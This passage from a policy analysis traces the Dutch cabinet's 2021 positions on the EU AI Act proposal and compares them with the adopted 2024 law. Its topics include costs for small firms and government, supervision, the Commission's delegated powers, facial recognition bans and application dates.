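The Commission's impact assessment contains a better argument for the cabinet's concern than the fiche does. A large company has more money and can spread the cost of learning the rules over more systems and customers. A bill of €10,000 equals about 6% of the €174,000 of value that the average small or medium-sized firm adds in a year, and 14% of the €69,000 added by the average firm with fewer than ten employees. The Commission still concluded that the requirements would not keep small firms out of the market, because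 most small firms would not make high-risk systems and the others would get support.

The Commission also compared the costs with those of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, on which 40% of small and medium-sized firms had spent more than €10,000 in the first year. The comparison made the AI costs look fairly ordinary. But members of the PVV, Geert Wilders's radical-right party, said that many business owners were still struggling with the costs of the GDPR and now faced a new wave of European rules.

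When the VVD asked whether the duties were proportionate for small firms, the cabinet cited a Commission consultation. More than three quarters of the companies had not named compliance costs as a possible obstacle, while at least 14% of small and medium-sized firms and 13% of large ones had. This is weak evidence that firms were unconcerned, because the percentages only show how many raised the subject in position papers on the 2020 White Paper, before there was a proposal whose costs they could estimate. A company that wrote about something else, such as the definition of high risk, may have worried about costs too.

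The cabinet said it did not know how many small firms the law would affect. It planned to find out more through an *MKB-toets*, a panel discussion in which small and medium-sized businesses consider whether a proposal is workable and how much of a burden it would be, and to use the results in the negotiations. Such a panel can show where an estimate for an average firm is wrong, for example because a start-up has no quality management system, but it cannot produce a reliable national total.

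### How sandboxes were meant to help

The Commission's main measure for small firms was the regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting where organisations could develop and test AI systems before release. Participants would follow an agreed plan for a limited time, with direct guidance from the supervisor. Small firms would get priority, but larger companies and public bodies could also take part.

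A sandbox would save firms money through guidance, not by exempting them from the requirements or the conformity assessment. A firm that can ask the supervisor what a rule means has less need to pay a lawyer or technical consultant, and is less likely to discover after launch that it has broken the law. Renda and colleagues had excluded outside advice from their estimates, so sandboxes would mostly reduce a cost that the €10,000 did not include. A small firm could not simply subtract the saving from that amount.

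The cabinet called sandboxes a good first step and wanted clear conditions for taking part. It also pointed to planned European test facilities and to regional innovation hubs, which would help small firms test new technology and find funding. The Commission acknowledged that this support would not fully offset the costs. Giving guidance also takes up supervisors' time, and the cabinet already thought they would have too few staff.

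### The bill for government

The cabinet expected a relatively large impact on the public sector, mainly because many of the high-risk uses are government tasks. Public bodies, including ministries, provinces and municipalities, would face costs when they developed a system, supplied it to other authorities or used it themselves.

The fiche does not estimate how many government systems would be high-risk, so it gives no total cost. For every hundred systems that public bodies build and use themselves, the Commission's figures imply a one-time cost of €1 million and annual costs of €500,000 to €800,000, excluding the costs of audits and delay. The cabinet did not set aside new money, and the ministries responsible would have to cover the costs from their own budgets.

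Supervision would cost extra. The Commission estimated 1 to 25 FTE per country, depending on how much expertise existing supervisors already had. According to the Commission's impact assessment, data protection authorities usually had 20 to 60 staff in small member states and 150 to 250 in large ones. Even 25 FTE would therefore match only a small data protection authority, although the law covered products, schools, employers and the police. The cabinet argued that several supervisors would need money, staff and expertise for their new tasks.

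In the passage on supervision, the cabinet only wondered whether 1 to 25 FTE would be enough. In the passage on government finances, it gave the "cautious estimate" that this number was too optimistic and that supervisors would need more. The PVV called the milder wording an enormous understatement. It argued that the Dutch data protection authority did not even have the means to guide compliance with the GDPR, and that it made no sense to introduce a law nobody could enforce.

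The PVV asked for an action plan. The cabinet replied that it shared the concern about staffing but could not yet say how many people supervisors would need. As a caretaker government, it left any expansion of the data protection authority to the next cabinet.

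## What did the Netherlands want changed, and what became of it?

The Dutch aims in May 2021 were mostly requests for clarity. According to the fiche from Kaag, the cabinet wanted:

- tighter definitions, settled early in the talks, and clarity about how the law would work in practice
- clearer bans, because it was possible to read them in several ways
- a good fit with other EU rules, such as the GDPR, the rules on police data and the regulations on medical devices
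- a clear division of work among supervisors
- supervision of AI in the courts by the judiciary itself, as with the courts' handling of personal data, to keep judges independent
- administrative duties that work but are as light as possible

Few governments would oppose any of this, so it is hard to tell whether the Netherlands got its way. The cabinet was much more precise about the Commission's powers and the timetable.

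### How much could the Commission decide alone?

The proposal let the Commission later supplement or amend non-essential parts of the law through delegated acts. The Commission could update the list of AI techniques, add uses to the high-risk list, change what the technical documentation must contain, and require outside assessment for some systems that providers could at first assess themselves. The cabinet agreed with this because AI changes quickly. It also noted that the annexes are part of the law, so the Commission can amend them only by delegated act.

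The cabinet objected to Article 73(2), which gave the Commission these powers indefinitely. It wanted a fixed term with tacit renewal, so that there would be a moment to evaluate how the Commission had used them.

The cabinet's other objection concerned a smaller power. Providers would have to keep monitoring high-risk systems after release, and under Article 61(3) the Commission would set a template for their monitoring plans in an implementing act, a measure that lays down uniform conditions for carrying out a law. A committee of member states normally votes on such acts, but Article 61(3) mentioned no committee, and the cabinet concluded that the member states would have no role. It asked for the examination procedure, in which the committee can block a draft. The proposal already used this procedure elsewhere, for example for the rules on regulatory sandboxes.

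By October the cabinet also wanted more influence over the annexes. After the SP called the Commission's large role undemocratic, the cabinet told the Tweede Kamer that member states and other interested parties should have a meaningful role in changing the annexes, and that it was studying the best procedure for this. The choice was limited because the cabinet had said in May that only a delegated act would do. The alternatives were better consultation beforehand or leaving the annexes for lawmakers to amend.

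### Three months to set up supervision

The regulation would enter into force 20 days after publication and apply 24 months later. The rules on national supervisors and on the bodies that carry out outside assessments would apply after three months.

The cabinet wanted a "(much) longer" period than three months to set up the authorities. A government has to choose them, divide tasks and powers among them and settle how they will work. The cabinet thought it could not make these decisions separately from the assessments and enforcement the authorities would carry out. It also expected to need a national implementing law. Three months would barely be enough to draft the law, which both houses of parliament would then have to pass.

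The cabinet was less worried about the 24 months before the Act would apply. In May it still had to examine whether that was feasible, and in October it described the period as normal for EU legislation and achievable in many cases.

### Did parliament know what the cabinet wanted?

Seven parties in the Tweede Kamer put 143 numbered questions to the cabinet. The CDA said it still could not tell what the cabinet's position was on several points, including the scope of the law and the risk-based approach. The party also asked what would satisfy the cabinet when the cabinet requested clarification. The cabinet referred the CDA to its answers to other parties, in which it mostly explained that it was still working on its positions.

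The cabinet had an excuse, since the Commission was still explaining the proposal to member states in workshops and had not yet covered every article. But a government that has asked only for clarity can call almost any later text a success, which an answer to the CDA's question would have prevented.

D66 complained that the fiches focused mainly on economic effects. The complaint applies more to the companion fiche, on investment and research, than to the fiche on the law, which discussed the constitutional rights that AI could endanger. But even there, the cabinet wrote one short paragraph about the bans and several pages about costs and procedures.

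### Seven points from the Rathenau Instituut

On 10 September 2021, the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch institute that studies how technology affects society, sent parliament seven suggestions for the law. The cabinet answered them on 15 October in *Reactie op Rathenau Instituut* (Blok, Grapperhaus and colleagues, 2021).

| The institute's suggestion | The cabinet's answer |
|---|---|
| Limit unconscious influence more strictly | The ban should be clear; it also prevents harm to society indirectly |
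| Protect more vulnerable groups from it | Yes |
| Sharpen the ban on social scoring by governments | The wording is precise enough in principle |
| Ban biometric identification in public, and not only by police | No |
| Extend the high-risk list | The Commission can add uses later; emotion recognition may need stricter rules |
| Assess whether systems work and benefit society | A good point, which the cabinet would consider |
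| Do not rely on transparency alone | The transparency duties are welcome |

The last answer avoids the institute's point, which was that transparency is insufficient. The cabinet had asked the same question itself in May.

The cabinet made its clearest commitment on vulnerable groups. The proposal banned systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children or people with disabilities in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. D66 and the CDA asked why the ban covered only these two groups, and D66 gave the example of women, who are the most frequent victims of extortion with fake pornography. The cabinet agreed that the ban should also protect others and said it would argue for this in the negotiations.

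The CDA also asked why exploiting people's vulnerabilities was forbidden only if it was likely to harm them. The cabinet replied that consumer law already treats some such exploitation as an unfair commercial practice. D66 and GroenLinks raised a similar problem with the ban on subliminal manipulation, which left out harm to society, such as damage to an election. The cabinet accepted the Commission's wording. It added that a supervisor would have to prove a violation, but could act before any harm occurred if harm was likely.

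The proposal banned social scoring only by public authorities. D66, the SP, GroenLinks and Volt asked about scoring by companies. The SP mentioned Uber, where customers and drivers rate each other, and Volt mentioned insurers. The cabinet said it was still considering its position. When GroenLinks asked whether scoring by companies was just as harmful, the cabinet replied mostly about subliminal techniques, which are covered by a different ban.

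On a single day, the cabinet also gave two rather different assessments of the ban on scoring by governments. It told the Rathenau Instituut that the text was in principle precise enough. It told D66 that the ban's many limits could prevent it from stopping discrimination and exclusion, and that the cabinet would work on better wording.

### Why the cabinet opposed a total ban on facial recognition

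The proposal prohibited the police from identifying people remotely and in real time in public spaces, for example by running live camera images through facial recognition software. It allowed three exceptions: finding missing children and victims of crime, preventing an acute threat such as a terrorist attack, and tracing suspects of serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority would normally have to approve the use in advance, and a member state that wanted to use the exceptions would have to set the conditions in national law.

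In the fiche, the cabinet supported both the ban and the exceptions. It called real-time identification a very serious infringement of fundamental rights, but could imagine a limited number of future cases in which it would be necessary.

The EU's data protection authorities wanted to go much further. In a joint opinion in June 2021, they called for bans on:

1. any automated recognition of human features in public spaces, including faces, voices and ways of walking
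2. systems that use biometric data to sort people by ethnicity, gender, political or sexual orientation, or other grounds on which discrimination is illegal
3. emotion recognition, except for medical or research purposes with suitable safeguards

Three ministers rejected all three on 18 October, in a letter in the Tweede Kamer's *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2021). They shared the authorities' concerns but argued that the law on fundamental rights mostly works by weighing interests. The state may infringe a right such as privacy only if a law provides for it, the infringement is necessary and proportionate, and no milder means would achieve the goal. The GDPR similarly prohibits the use of biometric data and then lists exceptions. Absolute prohibitions, such as the one on torture, are rare. The ministers thought that a ban without exceptions would also rule out lawful uses.

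If a ban was necessary, the cabinet preferred a specific one based on "no, unless" (*nee-tenzij*), which lawmakers could depart from for weighty reasons. It rejected the third ban as too vague because that ban had exceptions. It left open a more targeted ban on some emotion recognition systems, or adding them to the high-risk list.

This is a good argument against absolute bans in general, but it does not show that identifying everyone who walks across a square could ever be necessary and proportionate. There is also a practical case for a total ban, because a supervisor can enforce it without judging each use. D66 had hinted at this case when it said that the Dutch police had used facial recognition without a legal basis because the technology was available. The ministers accepted part of this reasoning, since they wrote that bans can help keep unlawful systems off the market before they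 do damage.

The cabinet expected the Commission's ban to have little immediate effect in the Netherlands. The police leadership had told the justice minister that it had not authorised real-time facial recognition in public spaces. The ban would still allow identification from recorded images, but the systems used for it would count as high-risk. GroenLinks asked whether the police could avoid the ban by waiting ten seconds. The cabinet replied that "real-time" included short delays and that it would press for a clearer definition.

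The cabinet saw no need to extend the ban to companies because the GDPR already left them little room to use facial recognition. It also stressed that the exceptions for the police did not themselves authorise any use. The Commission had confirmed that the police would still need a legal basis in other law.

### An argument about exceptions

Economics minister Stef Blok defended this position in a Tweede Kamer committee debate on 24 November 2021, ahead of a meeting of EU telecom ministers (*Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2021). Volt asked when it could ever be acceptable to sort people by ethnicity or sexual orientation. Blok answered that investigators sometimes have to do so to find out whether a system discriminates, and mentioned recent reports about the tax authority. A VVD member added that medicine has to distinguish between men and women.

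Lisa van Ginneken of D66 suggested a ban with an exception for such checks. Blok thought this would still forbid too much. But her proposal was a "no, unless" ban, the form the cabinet had said it preferred five weeks earlier, and lawmakers could have added medicine as a second exception. The examples also fit poorly, because the data protection authorities wanted to ban sorting people by biometric data. A researcher who compares tax files by nationality, or a doctor who reads a patient's sex in a medical record, does not need to do that.

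Van Ginneken also asked for a human rights test before anyone uses a high-risk system. Blok believed the conformity assessment already included one, but wanted his lawyers to check and promised a written answer.

### From the Telecom Council to a common position

The text was already changing in Brussels. Van Ginneken welcomed a new draft that protected people who were vulnerable for social or economic reasons. The PVV complained that members had to question the minister about draft articles that were not yet public.

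Blok acknowledged that he could promise little, because the Netherlands could not block the law on its own and had to find allies. He said the country often wanted stricter privacy rules than most others and ended up in a very small coalition, frequently with Germany.

The telecom ministers reviewed the negotiations on 3 December 2021 and agreed on a common position on 6 December 2022. They narrowed the definition of AI to systems that use machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based methods, extended the ban on social scoring to companies, and kept the wider protection for vulnerable people. The Netherlands had wanted the narrower definition and the wider protection, but this is weak evidence of Dutch influence because other governments wanted them too. Ireland, for example, had also criticised the definition.

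The clearest sign of a Dutch contribution concerns the supervision of general-purpose AI models, a subject that is not in the fiche. These are large models that can perform many different tasks. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer of 8 May 2024, the cabinet wrote that it had worked hard with other countries to have the EU supervise them. The AI Act gave this job to the AI Office, part of the Commission. This is the cabinet's own account, and it leaves out how much difference the Dutch effort made. In 2021 the cabinet had emphasised limiting the Commission's powers, but here it wanted a stronger role for the Commission where national supervisors might lack the expertise.

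### The AI Act, article by article

The final law is close to what the cabinet wanted on most points.

| What the cabinet wanted in 2021 | The AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| A tighter definition of AI | Article 3(1) covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs; the list of techniques is gone |
| Clarity about in-house systems | Articles 3(3) and 3(11) still include public bodies and systems for own use |
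| Clearer high-risk categories | Article 6(3) exempts listed uses that pose no significant risk, unless the system profiles people |
| Protection for more vulnerable groups | Article 5(1)(b) adds people in a vulnerable social or economic situation |
| No position yet on social scoring by companies | Article 5(1)(c) bans it for companies too |
| Real-time identification by police only in exceptional cases | Article 5(1)(h) keeps the ban and the exceptions |
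| No general ban on biometric sorting | Article 5(1)(g) bans using biometric data to infer race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, among other traits, with some exceptions |
| Possibly stricter rules for emotion recognition | Article 5(1)(f) bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons; most other uses are high-risk |
| A fit with the GDPR | Article 2(7) leaves EU data protection law in force |
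| A clear division of supervision | Article 70 requires each country to appoint authorities and a single point of contact |
| Supervision of courts within the judiciary | Article 74(8) forbids supervisors to interfere with courts' judicial work |
| Delegated powers for a fixed term | Article 97(2) grants them for five years, with tacit renewal |
| A committee for the monitoring-plan template | Article 72(3) requires the examination procedure |
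| Far more than three months to set up supervision | Article 113 allows twelve months |

The two technical Dutch demands about the Commission's powers match the outcome most closely. The Commission also has to report on its use of delegated acts before each five-year term ends.

The new definition excludes software that only follows rules written by people, and so leaves out many of the simple systems that worried the cabinet. The decision tree that the municipality built from old case files would still count as an AI system because the software derived its rules from data, but it would not count if officials had written the same yes-or-no questions themselves.

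The final Act protects more vulnerable people than the proposal did, but fewer than Blok had argued for. When Van Ginneken asked about women, LGBT people and migrants, Blok said the cabinet wanted to extend the ban. Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. A migrant in poverty would probably qualify, but being a woman or gay is not enough in itself.

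The cabinet kept the exceptions it wanted for biometric identification, but lawmakers narrowed the one for suspects. It now applies only to sixteen types of crime, such as terrorism, murder and rape, and only if the maximum sentence is at least four years. In the 2021 debate, Van Ginneken had called the category of serious crime much too broad, while Blok had considered it narrow enough.

The law also gives people some of the rights the cabinet had not asked for. Organisations must tell people when they use an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them (Article 26(11)). People can complain to a supervisor (Article 85) and, if such a decision seriously affects them, ask what part the system played in it (Article 86). Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use most of these systems (Article 27). This assessment is close to the test Van Ginneken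 wanted and separate from the conformity assessment that Blok thought already covered it.

### When do the rules apply?

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the rules on general-purpose models and national authorities since 2 August 2025. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the date for most other rules, including those for the uses in Annex III, and 2 August 2027 for high-risk systems in regulated products.

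In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The rules would apply no later than 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products. Organisations planning for compliance should therefore check the amended law rather than rely on the dates in the 2024 text.

The original proposal set no deadline for older government systems, but Article 111(2) of the 2024 text requires older high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030, even if nobody changes them.

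The cabinet postponed its choice of supervisors until it knew the final law. Blok said in 2021 that the candidates included the data protection authority, the telecom agency and the food safety authority. In the Eerste Kamer, GroenLinks, Labour and the Socialists asked for a specialised AI supervisor, or at least proper funding if an existing one took on the work. In November 2024 the data protection authority and the former telecom agency, now called the RDI, recommended a mixed system. Existing inspectorates would supervise AI in the products they already cover. The data protection authority would supervise most Annex III uses and, together with the RDI, coordinate the work.

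The final law allowed twelve months for appointing supervisors, up from the three the Commission had first proposed, but the Netherlands still missed the deadline of 2 August 2025. It also had no implementing law by then.
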